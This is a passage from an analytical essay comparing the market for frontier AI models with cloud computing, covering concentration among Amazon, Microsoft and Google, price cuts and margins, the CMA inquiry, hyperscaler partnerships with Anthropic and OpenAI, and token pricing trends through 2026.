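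The rule could also strengthen the case for publishing weights. A laboratory that can't rent enough chips to serve foreign customers can still reach them by letting American hosting companies run its models. Fireworks, one such company, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to SemiAnalysis. But unless the host pays for a licence, the laboratory earns nothing from those tokens to help train its next model.

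## How cloud computing came to be dominated by three firms

Amodei bases his forecast of three or four sellers partly on cloud computing, in which firms rent out processing power, storage and software over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61% of worldwide cloud spending in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon once had hardly any serious competitors, and later all three firms cut their prices steeply. This history is therefore also relevant to the forecasts that one firm will dominate and that prices will be too low to leave a profit.

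### From one leader to three

Amazon started selling cloud services in 2006. Microsoft, Google and IBM followed in 2008 and Oracle in 2016, according to *Appendix E* of an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Amazon's head start was longer than these dates suggest, because every firm began with a small part of today's range, and Microsoft and Google were slow to offer infrastructure services, which rent out processing and storage. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Boom Continues as Quarterly IaaS/PaaS Revenues Exceed $2B*, from early 2013, still described the two firms as trying to catch up through recent launches.

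Amazon's early market share depends on what counts as cloud computing. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Fortune (2014) that Amazon had up to 75% of the market for "cloud platforms" in 2013 and Microsoft had 15%. Synergy Research Group, which counts more kinds of service, gave Amazon about 28%. Even so, Microsoft, Google and IBM together had only 63% as much cloud revenue as Amazon in spring 2013, according to Synergy's *IBM, Microsoft and Google Still Playing Catch-Up with Amazon in IaaS/PaaS Market* (2013).

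The table gives Synergy's estimates since then. The trade magazine Mission Critical published the 2014 and 2015 estimates, and the later ones come from *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025) and *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

| Period | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 28% | 10% | 5% | 43% |
| 2015 | 31% | 9% | 4% | 44% |
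| Third quarter of 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

Amazon's share peaked later than the table shows, at a little over 32% in 2021. From 2014 to 2026, Amazon lost two percentage points, while Microsoft gained nine and Google eleven. Microsoft's gain is approximate because in 2024 Synergy Research Group changed how it treats Microsoft, according to a footnote to its *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*. Amazon did not turn its early lead into a monopoly on either measure. Forrester's analyst already expected Amazon's 75% share to drop to about 65% by the end of 2014.

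The three firms' joint share also depends on which services are counted. Synergy's totals include private systems that a provider hosts for a single customer. Without them, the three firms' share was 72% in the third quarter of 2022, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Q3 Cloud Spending Up Over $11 Billion YoY*. Gartner (2025), which measured infrastructure services alone, ranked the same firms as the top three in 2024, ahead of Alibaba and Huawei.

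Many early competitors left or shrank. Rackspace, a Texas hosting company, had 3% of the market in 2014 but was no longer among the five leaders that Mission Critical listed for 2015. It turned to managing customers' systems on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Telecom companies had rushed into the market around 2013, but Verizon, one of the largest, closed its public cloud in 2016, as did HP. IBM stayed in the market, but its share fell from 7% in 2015 to about 1% in 2026.

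These firms failed in a market whose quarterly revenue grew about 75-fold, from $2.25 billion in the spring of 2013 to $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though the newer figure covers somewhat more services. Under Ford and Stern's formula for an industry with a fixed cost of entry, a market 75 times as large holds nearly nine times as many firms. The leaders' share rose instead, which fits Sutton's account of industries where firms spend more as the market grows.

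### What the price cuts did to profits

Google and Amazon cut their storage prices within days of each other in late 2012. In March 2014 Google cut the price of basic computing by about a third. Amazon announced cuts the next day, and Microsoft followed within a week.

Byrne, Corrado and Sichel built price indexes for Amazon's computing, storage and database services in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*. A price index tracks the cost of the same service over time, so it shows price cuts even when customers move to more expensive services. All three indexes fell faster from the start of 2014, at double-digit annual rates. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 70% in 2015 and 55% in 2016, according to *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud* (2018), the NBER's summary of the paper.

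Amazon's annual accounts show what was left after costs.

| Year | Cloud revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4.6 billion | $0.5 billion | 10% |
| 2016 | $12.2 billion | $3.1 billion | 25% |
| 2024 | $107.6 billion | $39.8 billion | 37% |

The margin more than doubled in the two years when prices were falling fastest. Revenue grew 2.6-fold and operating costs 2.2-fold. If prices fell by 10% a year, Amazon must have sold about 3.2 times as much. Its cost per unit would then have fallen by about a third, while its price fell by 19%. If prices fell faster than that, so did the cost per unit. Amazon escaped the outcome of Bertrand's price war because its cost per unit fell faster than its prices.

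The price war probably hurt smaller sellers more. Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google together had 41% of the market in the second quarter of 2013, 46% a year later and 54% the year after that, according to Mission Critical's *The Big Four Cloud Providers Are Leaving The Rest Of The Market*. In the year to the second quarter of 2015, the four firms' revenue grew by 84% on average, compared with 33% for everyone else. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Fierce Network that Amazon and Microsoft then benefited when the "super-aggressive price competition" of early 2014 slowed.

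Low prices were only part of the reason customers chose the big firms. In October 2014 the research firm 451 Research priced a typical web application at many providers and found an average of $2.56 an hour, compared with an average of $2.36 for Amazon, Microsoft and Google (Rogers 2014, *Cloud Price Index October 2014*). For plain virtual machines, without databases or other extras, the three firms charged $0.78, more than the overall average of $0.73. A small provider could therefore match or beat their price for plain virtual machines and still lose customers who wanted the extras.

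#### Returns on capital

The CMA compared each firm's return on capital employed (yearly profit divided by the money invested in the business) with its cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders expect for the risk. It did so because data centres require so much investment that an operating margin is a poor guide to whether a business earns more than its investors require. A firm that earns $20 billion on $100 billion of capital has a return of 20%. If its investors require 10%, it earns $10 billion more than they require. In a competitive market, this excess profit should attract new firms until it disappears.

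The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) found that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years. The finding is firmer for Amazon, which publishes separate accounts for its cloud business. Microsoft told the CMA that it has no figures for the operating profit of Azure, its cloud service. The closest unit with usable accounts also includes products such as Windows Server, which customers run on their own machines.

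Google's cloud business first reported a profit in 2023, fifteen years after Google entered the market. The CMA did not calculate its return on capital because the return would have been negative for most of its history. Only a firm that could absorb many years of losses could take third place in this market, and Google could cover them with its advertising profits.

### Why the number of large sellers stayed small

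A cloud provider has to build data centres and networks before it can serve anyone, and most of that money is a sunk cost. The CMA also found economies of scale, some of which come from operations. Byrne and colleagues suggest that cloud firms make much of their own equipment and keep it busier than individual businesses kept theirs.

Cloud providers keep their servers busy by sharing them among many customers. If a company needs 10 servers on most days but 30 on one day in ten, it has to own 30 to run everything itself. A cloud with 100 such customers, whose busy days fall at random, needs about 1,200 servers on an average day and would rarely need more than 1,400, or 14 per customer. With 10,000 customers, it needs about 12.2 per customer. Moving to the smaller cloud therefore saves 16 servers per customer, while moving from there to the larger one saves only about 1.8 more. Sharing explains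 why companies stopped running their own servers better than it explains why only three clouds grew large.

Each of the three firms offers hundreds of services on top of raw computing, such as databases, security tools and data analysis. Customers want to find most of what they need in one place, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counts this preference as a barrier to entry. Specialised software companies sell many of the same services, but they run on the big providers' infrastructure, so they put little pressure on the price of that infrastructure.

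A wide range of services also makes customers harder to win away. The providers' services differ in their features and interfaces, so a company that built its software around Amazon's database has to rewrite part of it to use Microsoft's. Its engineers may know only one system. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. At that rate, more than 90% would still be with the same provider after ten years.

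Amazon could still lose share because the market kept growing. Suppose a leader has 32% of a market that then doubles. If it keeps every existing customer but wins only 20% of the new spending, its share falls to 26%. Microsoft and Google could therefore gain share by doing well among companies still moving out of their own server rooms and existing customers with new projects, without persuading many of Amazon's customers to leave.

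#### Fees for moving data out

Cloud providers usually charge nothing to bring data in but charge an egress fee to move it out. Suppose that storing a gigabyte costs 2 cents a month and moving it out costs 8 cents. Customers who leave pay the equivalent of four months' storage once, which is annoying but unlikely to keep them from leaving. Customers who store data in one cloud and analyse all of it in another every month pay the fee each time, so their monthly bill rises from 2 cents to 10 cents per gigabyte.

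The fee therefore discourages customers from using two clouds together even more than it discourages them from leaving. It most affects small customers and those who store a lot of data, because it makes up the largest share of their bills. Large customers often use several clouds, according to the CMA, but they still spend most of their money with one main provider.

#### Discounts and existing customers

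Many large customers promise to spend a certain amount in return for a discount. Suppose a company buys services worth $10 million at list prices and gets 10% off for committing to the full amount, so it pays $9 million. If it moves $2 million of those services to a rival and loses the discount on the rest, it still pays its old provider $8 million. The rival has to charge less than $1 million for the $2 million of services to save the customer any money.

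The CMA examined the actual agreements and concluded that rivals can compete against them profitably, even though they look like a strong barrier. It reached a similar view of free credits for new customers, but warned that these could do harm if they became more generous. Technology and egress fees lock customers in more than discounts do.

Microsoft also had the advantage that companies already used its software. The CMA found that Amazon and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for a product, such as Windows Server or the database SQL Server, than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers pay. If Microsoft charges its own customers $100 for a licence and Amazon $120, Amazon has to sell the computing that goes with it for $20 less to match Microsoft's total price. Microsoft does not offer some products to rivals at all, and customers usually cannot use licences they already own on Amazon's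 or Google's cloud. Use of some of this software is heavily concentrated on Azure, which the CMA attributes at least partly to the licensing terms.

This makes the history harder to use as evidence about competition. Microsoft caught up with Amazon partly by building a good cloud service and partly by making its older products more expensive to use on rival clouds. A challenger without such products might not have done as well.

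### The British inquiry and the European switching rules

The CMA's final decision, published on 31 July 2025, reported that British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of infrastructure services in Britain and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5–10%. Amazon's and Microsoft's shares alone add between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which puts infrastructure services at or above the American threshold for high concentration. Synergy's worldwide figures for late 2026 give a lower index, about 1,350, because they cover more services and because many small sellers share the rest of the market.

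The CMA concluded that competition was not working well. Besides concentration, it objected to Microsoft's licensing and to the egress fees and technical obstacles that keep customers from switching or combining clouds. As an illustration, it calculated that British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% above a competitive level, but it did not estimate how far above that level they really were. It had found that some prices had risen in recent years and others had fallen.

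The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services. Under British law, this status lets the CMA set binding rules for a particular company. The board chose a softer course. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, the two firms agreed to several changes for British customers:

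- no egress fees for at least 180 days once a customer decides to move one or more services
- lower fees for moving data between clouds that a customer uses together
- direct connections between their data centres and with Google's
- a clear way for customers and competitors to ask for technical information

Kirkwood (2026) reports some debate about whether the CMA was doing enough by accepting voluntary steps. The CMA wrote that it did not yet know how much the changes would widen customers' choice. It had seen no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, and in May it opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software.

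Six months later, the CMA found that both firms had dropped the fees for leaving and had begun connecting their data centres to rivals'. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). It will check again in spring 2027 and could still open a full investigation. On the same day, 16 October, it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Windows, Office and databases. Microsoft disagrees and says its products work with competitors'. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

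The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, regulates switching between cloud providers. A provider cannot demand more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and it normally has 30 days to complete the move. It may charge only what the switch costs it, and from 12 January 2027 it may charge nothing. It can still recover its costs when a customer uses two clouds side by side and moves data between them.

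These rules have already influenced what providers offer elsewhere. Google told the CMA that it considered the Data Act's timelines when it chose a 60-day period for its worldwide free switching programme, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. But for many customers, the exit fee is smaller than the cost of rewriting their software. A company that built its software around Amazon's database still has to rewrite it to switch. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce that work somewhat, and both Amazon and Microsoft now offer agents that help move software to their clouds.

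### New sellers since 2023

Small cloud companies as a group lost market share for years, until demand for AI chips changed that. CoreWeave, which rents out chips for training and running AI models, had almost no cloud revenue at the end of 2023. Two years later it was taking in more than $1.5 billion a quarter and ranked among the ten largest providers, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Oracle, which entered the market ten years after Amazon, increased its share from 3% to 4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

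SpaceX, with 3% of the market, and Anthropic, with 2%, entered the top ten that quarter. The line between sellers and customers has blurred, since Anthropic rents much of its own computing from other firms in the ranking. Spending on sellers other than the big three grew by about 66% in a year, compared with 52% for the three together. As a result, the big three's joint share fell from 63% to 61%, its first clear decline in several years.

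The decline in share came from Amazon and Microsoft, while Google's share reached a record. All three firms' cloud revenue still grew from a year earlier, by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google, though Google's figure also includes its office software.

The newcomers may not compete with the three firms in their older business. In 2025 the CMA concluded that renting AI chips is not a substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure, and that a small number of AI developers made up most of the customers. A bank, for example, cannot move its payment systems from Amazon's cloud to a warehouse of graphics processors. On this view, CoreWeave has grown in a new market, which Synergy counts together with the old one, and the old market may be as concentrated as before.

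Some of the newcomers may also not last. Dinsdale told Haranas that many "will find profitability a huge challenge" and that he expects consolidation. Rackspace and Verizon also sold cloud services in a booming market. The new companies depend on far fewer customers, and those customers, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, are now building or renting capacity wherever they can find it.

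## Where the comparison with cloud computing holds and where it fails

Amodei expects about as few companies to sell language models as sell cloud computing, but the two markets differ in several ways. The table shows whether each difference points to fewer or more sellers of frontier models than of large-scale cloud services.

| Feature | Cloud computing | Frontier models | Sellers of models |
|---|---|---|---|
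| Entry cost | High, but firms could start small | High from the start, rising about 3.5-fold a year | Fewer |
| Life of the asset | About five years for a server | Months for a leading model | Fewer |
| Copying through the product | Impossible | Partly possible, by distillation | More |
| Likeness of products | Plain computing alike, other services different | Disputed | Unclear |
| Leaving a supplier | Under 1% of customers switch each year | Many customers already pay two | More |
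| Renting the key input | Newcomers had to build | Newcomers can rent chips | More |

### The six features

Cloud companies could start small and add data centres as customers arrived, whereas a new frontier laboratory has to match the best models at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, puts the company's commitments to buy compute at about $800 billion. Yet Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. The harder part of entry may be persuading data-centre owners that a new company will be able to pay them for the next ten years.

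A model also has much less time than a data centre to earn back its cost. Suppose each costs $10 billion. If the data centre lasts five years, it has to bring in $2 billion a year after running costs. If the model lasts six months, it has to bring in money at a rate of $20 billion a year after running costs. Customers who together pay $60 billion a year above running costs could support 30 such data centres but only three such models. A model's short life also makes the leader easier to overtake, because a newcomer only has to match the latest generation, as xAI did within two years of its founding.

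The most important difference is that a language model's answers can be used to help copy it. A company that sends questions to Claude could train a competing model on the answers, whereas storing records with Amazon doesn't help a company build a data centre. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, found that at least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

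Distillation weakens Amodei's forecast because he relies on the cost of entry to keep newcomers out. But it replaces only part of the work of building a model, so it adds more sellers behind the frontier than at it.

In his interview with Patel, Amodei called cloud computing "very undifferentiated". That is true of plain computing but not of the databases and other services that tie customers to one cloud. The cloud's high margins may come from those services. If models are as interchangeable as Narayanan and Kapur think, the cloud precedent suggests that laboratories too will need to earn their profits from other products.

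Customers can leave an AI laboratory more easily than a cloud provider. Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of a Reuters report on Anthropic's draft prospectus. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of the company's revenue in 2025. A newcomer with a better model could win such customers quickly but could lose them just as fast.

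Google had to build data centres before it could challenge Amazon, but Anthropic became a leading seller while renting much of its compute. Renting works only when the owners have spare chips. The FTC found that AI developers reported waits of several months at the major clouds in late 2023, and that one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups.

Copying and renting make it easier to offer a good model than to build a good cloud, but continuing to offer the best model is harder because costs are rising and models are short-lived. These differences suggest that the frontier could have no more developers than there are large cloud providers, and possibly fewer, with many more firms selling models that are a few months behind.

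### How the two markets are joined

The same companies also operate in both cloud computing and language models, so these are not the separate markets that the comparison assumes. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, rent it compute, sell its models to their own customers and develop competing models.

After the planned listing, Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares would generally carry no votes, and the founders' company would hold 50.1% of the voting power. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

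Much of the early investment went back to the investor as payment for cloud computing. Amazon first invested $4 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. The spending commitments have since grown much faster than the investments. Amazon has now invested $18 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with it by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Most of the $110 billion will have to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors.

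Anthropic also owes at least $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, bringing the total to $276.2 billion. It must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as the clouds deliver it, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The total is about four years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic is bound by these obligations while its customers are free to leave, and warns that slower demand would put heavy pressure on margins.

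#### Where the money from a resold model goes

Amazon offers access to models through a service called Bedrock. Amazon bills businesses that use Claude there, but Anthropic is legally the seller and counts the whole price as revenue. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* that Amazon earns a fee for the chips and a share of the sale. They write for SemiAnalysis, and most of their figures are estimates.

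In 2025, Anthropic made $2.16 billion, or 47% of its revenue, from sales through Amazon and Google. Reuters calculated that the two companies' share was about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar. Cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026.

Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through Bedrock. Amazon takes $16 as its share of the sale and charges Anthropic $40 for the chips, so Amazon receives $56 and Anthropic keeps $44 for research, staff and profit. If running the chips costs Amazon $25, it keeps $31, or 55% of what it receives. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate roughly the same operating margin for Bedrock in early 2026, compared with 37% for Amazon's whole cloud business in 2024.

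Anthropic gives up part of the price to reach Amazon's existing customers and to use chips without signing a long lease. Amazon earns a higher margin than it would from leasing the chips, but it takes the risk that nobody buys the tokens.

#### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The FTC examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using internal documents up to September 2024. The cloud companies had together invested more than $20 billion in return for equity, a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, the right to be consulted or to receive preferential treatment. At least one developer could not release a model through its own API before offering it on its partner's cloud, or keep substantially better models for its direct customers.

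The cloud partners also received information that other companies lacked. One saw weekly revenue trends, and another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for AI's future infrastructure needs. FTC staff warned that a cloud company might use such information to build competing products, or might limit the compute available to developers other than its partner. They also thought that spending commitments and exclusive contracts could make it hard for a developer to switch cloud providers.

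The report did not find that anyone had broken the law, and its staff treated the effect on competition as outside its scope. But Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Two Republican commissioners supported the report only in part, as the title of the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) indicates. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, nevertheless expected closer scrutiny under the new administration. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapur wrote that the American and British authorities were still watching the market and were focusing their analysis on chips, data centres and models rather than the products built on them.

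Some of the terms have loosened since the study. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but by May 2026 Amazon was selling OpenAI's models and Microsoft was selling Claude.

### Who profits when rivals can copy a model

In 1986 the economist David Teece explained why inventors often earn less from an invention than other firms do. An inventor profits if it can keep rivals from using its knowledge, which Teece called appropriability. If it can't, the profit tends to go to whoever controls the complementary assets needed to sell the invention, such as factories, distribution or a trusted brand. For example, the main patents on synthetic insulin expired more than two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market.

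Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied this argument to AI in 2024. They doubted that patents or secrecy would keep rivals out for long, and named six complementary assets that might:

- computing systems for training
- the capacity to serve customers
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for measuring models
- large amounts of private training data
- feedback from users that improves the model

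They predicted that a few firms would dominate, most likely the existing technology giants. Start-ups would build applications on these firms' models, much as app developers depend on Apple and Google. MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace* adds that newcomers would probably have to rent the assets they lacked.

Meta's Llama leaked in 2023, and by the end of that year start-ups and academic groups had based 30% of their new language models on it or its direct descendants. Customers still widely adopted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so free access to a good model was not enough to displace them. Azoulay and colleagues thought a "rogue" giant such as Meta might keep the market open by giving its models away to help its other businesses. Meta has since moved to closed models, and Chinese developers now publish the best open ones.

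Azoulay and colleagues' prediction that a few firms would lead has held up better than their prediction of which firms. OpenAI and Anthropic lead without having owned a large cloud, although Azoulay and colleagues allowed for new companies at the top. Several firms rent out compute, so no single compute owner can demand all the profit. Amazon also can't easily replace Claude, which gives Anthropic some bargaining power.

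That power depends on Claude being hard to copy. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model such as Kimi can often keep whatever customers pay above its costs. If distillation made all models equally easy to replace, more of the profit would go to the companies that own data centres and customer relationships, as Teece's argument implies.

### Whether hyperscalers want one model company or several

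The hyperscalers could use their assets to extend their oligopoly into models. In internal documents seen by the FTC's investigators, at least one of them described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Microsoft and Google can include their assistants, Copilot and Gemini, in office software that businesses already buy. Narayanan and Kapur point out that AI then appears to cost the customer nothing extra, which is difficult for an independent laboratory to match. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies can see its prices and terms, and that this might affect how much compute they give it and how hard they promote Claude.

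But a cloud with a wide choice of good models attracts more customers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues consider access to frontier models the most important difference between services like Bedrock, and estimate that at least 80–90% of Bedrock's customers use Anthropic's models. Amazon would lose much of this business if it offered only its own models. In May 2026 no cloud sold Claude, GPT and Gemini together, so each could still gain by adding another supplier.

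Google has the strongest reason to favour its own model. Suppose again that a customer spends $100 and costs Google $25 to serve. Google keeps $75 if the customer chooses Gemini, but only $31 if they choose Claude on the same terms as in the Bedrock example. Offering Claude is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 41% of Claude buyers would otherwise have chosen Gemini. Google's stake in Anthropic raises that threshold only to about 45%. A shortage of chips lowers it, because a chip that runs Claude can't run Gemini at the same time.

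The hyperscalers' behaviour so far fits a market with several model companies better than an attempt to take over that market. They have added models from each other's partners to their services and accepted non-voting shares in Anthropic. However, they would survive a failed partnership more easily than a laboratory would. One cloud company wrote that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. Some companies in the FTC study also recognised that a cloud company might one day buy its partner outright. Laboratories that are independent today might have to accept such an offer if revenue fell far short of the spending commitments.

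### Fibre, airlines and chip factories

Cloud computing is an unusually favourable precedent for the firms building AI. Narayanan and Kapur compared AI with six industries that need a lot of capital. Builders kept high margins in only two of them, cloud computing and chip fabrication. Airlines typically earn net margins of 2–4%, often less than their cost of capital. Fibre-network prices crashed in the early 2000s. American railways earned an estimated 15% a year until 1860, counting indirect returns, but many went bankrupt once capacity caught up with demand.

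TSMC kept its margins by becoming almost the only maker of the most advanced chips. Its customers can't learn to run a chip factory by buying chips, a protection that sellers of language models lack. An AI laboratory could reach a similar position only if its research moved faster than others could copy it.

Laboratories rent chips much as airlines can lease aircraft, and their customers can switch providers, just as passengers can choose a different airline for every trip. But many businesses now pay several times as much for a better model, while few passengers would pay five times the normal fare to fly on a newer aircraft. If cheaper models become good enough for most work, laboratories will become more like airlines.

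A surplus of AI compute may not last as long as the one in the fibre crash. Fibre cables stay useful for decades, so excess capacity can hold prices down for a long time. Amazon writes off its servers over five years, and new chips make old ones uncompetitive even sooner. A glut could still bankrupt laboratories with large fixed commitments before it ended, and the hyperscalers would be well placed to buy what was left of them.

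## What prices and profits show so far

Under the three forecasts, the best models would be priced high if one or two firms dominate, moderately above cost if Amodei is right, and close to cost in a commodity market. By one measure, the cost of matching an old model has already fallen a thousandfold, but this doesn't show that the best models are sold in a commodity market, because their price has followed a different path.

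### Two prices that move differently

Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a test. For GPT-4's score on a set of doctoral-level science questions, that price fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and scores, it fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were also the most recent, so it was less clear that they would last.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer and much lower estimate, that prices fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It is based on the cost of running each model on a whole test, which includes the added cost of long answers even when each token is cheap. The rate also varies with difficulty. On the science questions, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

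The price of the best model on sale need not fall. In the same data, the cost of running the leading models on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and reasoned for longer.

The table gives list prices per million tokens. Prices for OpenAI's models come from the company's *GPT-6 Astra* page and rate card, and from the price trackers ScriptByAI, UsagePricing (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

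| Date | Model | Type | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | closed | $30 | $60 |
| December 2024 | o1 | closed | $15 | $60 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | open-weight | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| Summer 2025 | Qwen 235B | open-weight | $0.18 | not given |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | closed | $1.25 | $10 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | closed | $2.50 | $15 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | closed | $10 | $50 |
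| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | closed | $2 | $10 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | $8 | $40 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | $8 | $40 |

OpenAI's flagship output price fell sixfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then rose fivefold by September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's output tokens cost only a third less than GPT-4's did in 2023. Across the market, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years and those of the middle class every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed almost no trend.

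The rapid fall in the price of a given level of capability is weak evidence that margins are shrinking. Many firms compete to host the same open-weight models, so Gundlach and colleagues use the trend in those models' prices to measure how much cheaper the technology has become. Closed models' prices fell only slightly faster, so most of the fall came from better chips and better algorithms, with the algorithms lowering prices about threefold a year. Amazon's cloud margins likewise rose while it cut prices, because its technology was also getting cheaper.

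### Why the price of a token misleads

A customer pays for finished work, and models differ greatly in how many tokens they use to finish it. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares two Anthropic models on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's changes are good enough to add to real software. Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 a task. Opus 5.5 averaged $12.82 for nearly the same score, even though its tokens cost half as much. If both used a similar mix of tokens, Opus used nearly four times as many (2 × 12.82 / 6.72 = 3.8).

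The effort setting, which controls how long a model works on a problem, matters even more. Opus ran at its highest setting and Fable at a lower one. At its highest setting, Fable cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than it did one setting down.

Sellers also charge much less for cached tokens, which are text the model has already processed. This matters for agents, which reread their earlier work at every step. Suppose an agent rereads 100,000 tokens on each of 100 steps. At the rates in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, those 10 million cached tokens would cost $2 with Fable 5.2 and $10 with GPT-6 Astra, although Fable's ordinary prices are only 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's.

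### The price cuts of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at double its previous flagship's price, according to the infrastructure company Yotta Labs (2026). Nineteen days later it halved the price of the tier below with GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic cut its top price by 20% on 9 November, and eight days later GPT-6.2 Astra matched it.

OpenAI's September prices are close to what the Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* recommends for a closed seller facing cheap open-weight models. In the paper's analysis, customers who gain little from AI take the open model, and those who gain most stay with the premium one. The seller should cut prices for the customers in between, who are most tempted to leave.

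Pricing in November looks more like Bertrand's price war, but OpenAI matched Anthropic's price instead of undercutting it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that closed sellers rarely changed their prices in 2025. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open models. Prices are still well above serving costs. If Anthropic had a gross margin of 65% before its price cut and its costs stayed the same, the cut lowered the margin to 56%.

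### How buyers have responded

Demirer and colleagues studied usage on OpenRouter and on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. They found that the price of a GPT-4-class model had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price OpenRouter's customers paid was fairly stable during 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2–4 per million output tokens.

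Buyers moved to better models as prices fell. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on a capability index in January and from one scoring 0.44 in December. The index ran from about 0.1 for GPT-3.5 to just over 0.7 for the best model of December 2025. Still, about 90% of tokens came from models scoring 0.6 or less. Programmers used models nearer the frontier, while translation customers paid an average of only $0.17 per million input tokens.

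Demirer and colleagues also estimated that the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%, was just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price raises use 2.14-fold, so revenue grows by 7% while the cost of serving customers more than doubles. A price cut then raises profit only if the seller's costs fall or it wins customers from rivals. The estimate comes from daily price differences between firms hosting the same model, so the whole market's response is probably weaker in the short run. Over several years it could be much stronger, as companies find new uses for cheap models.

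The evidence is mixed on whether developers can win customers from their rivals. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that a new model rarely takes much demand from other developers' models. But Forlini cites reporting that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, gained ground on Anthropic's Claude Code in 2026 because it was cheaper.

#### Cheap models that few people used

Open-weight models offer an even larger discount, but for a long time most buyers ignored it. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. They cost six times as much as open models, the best of which scored about 90% as well as closed models on leading benchmarks.

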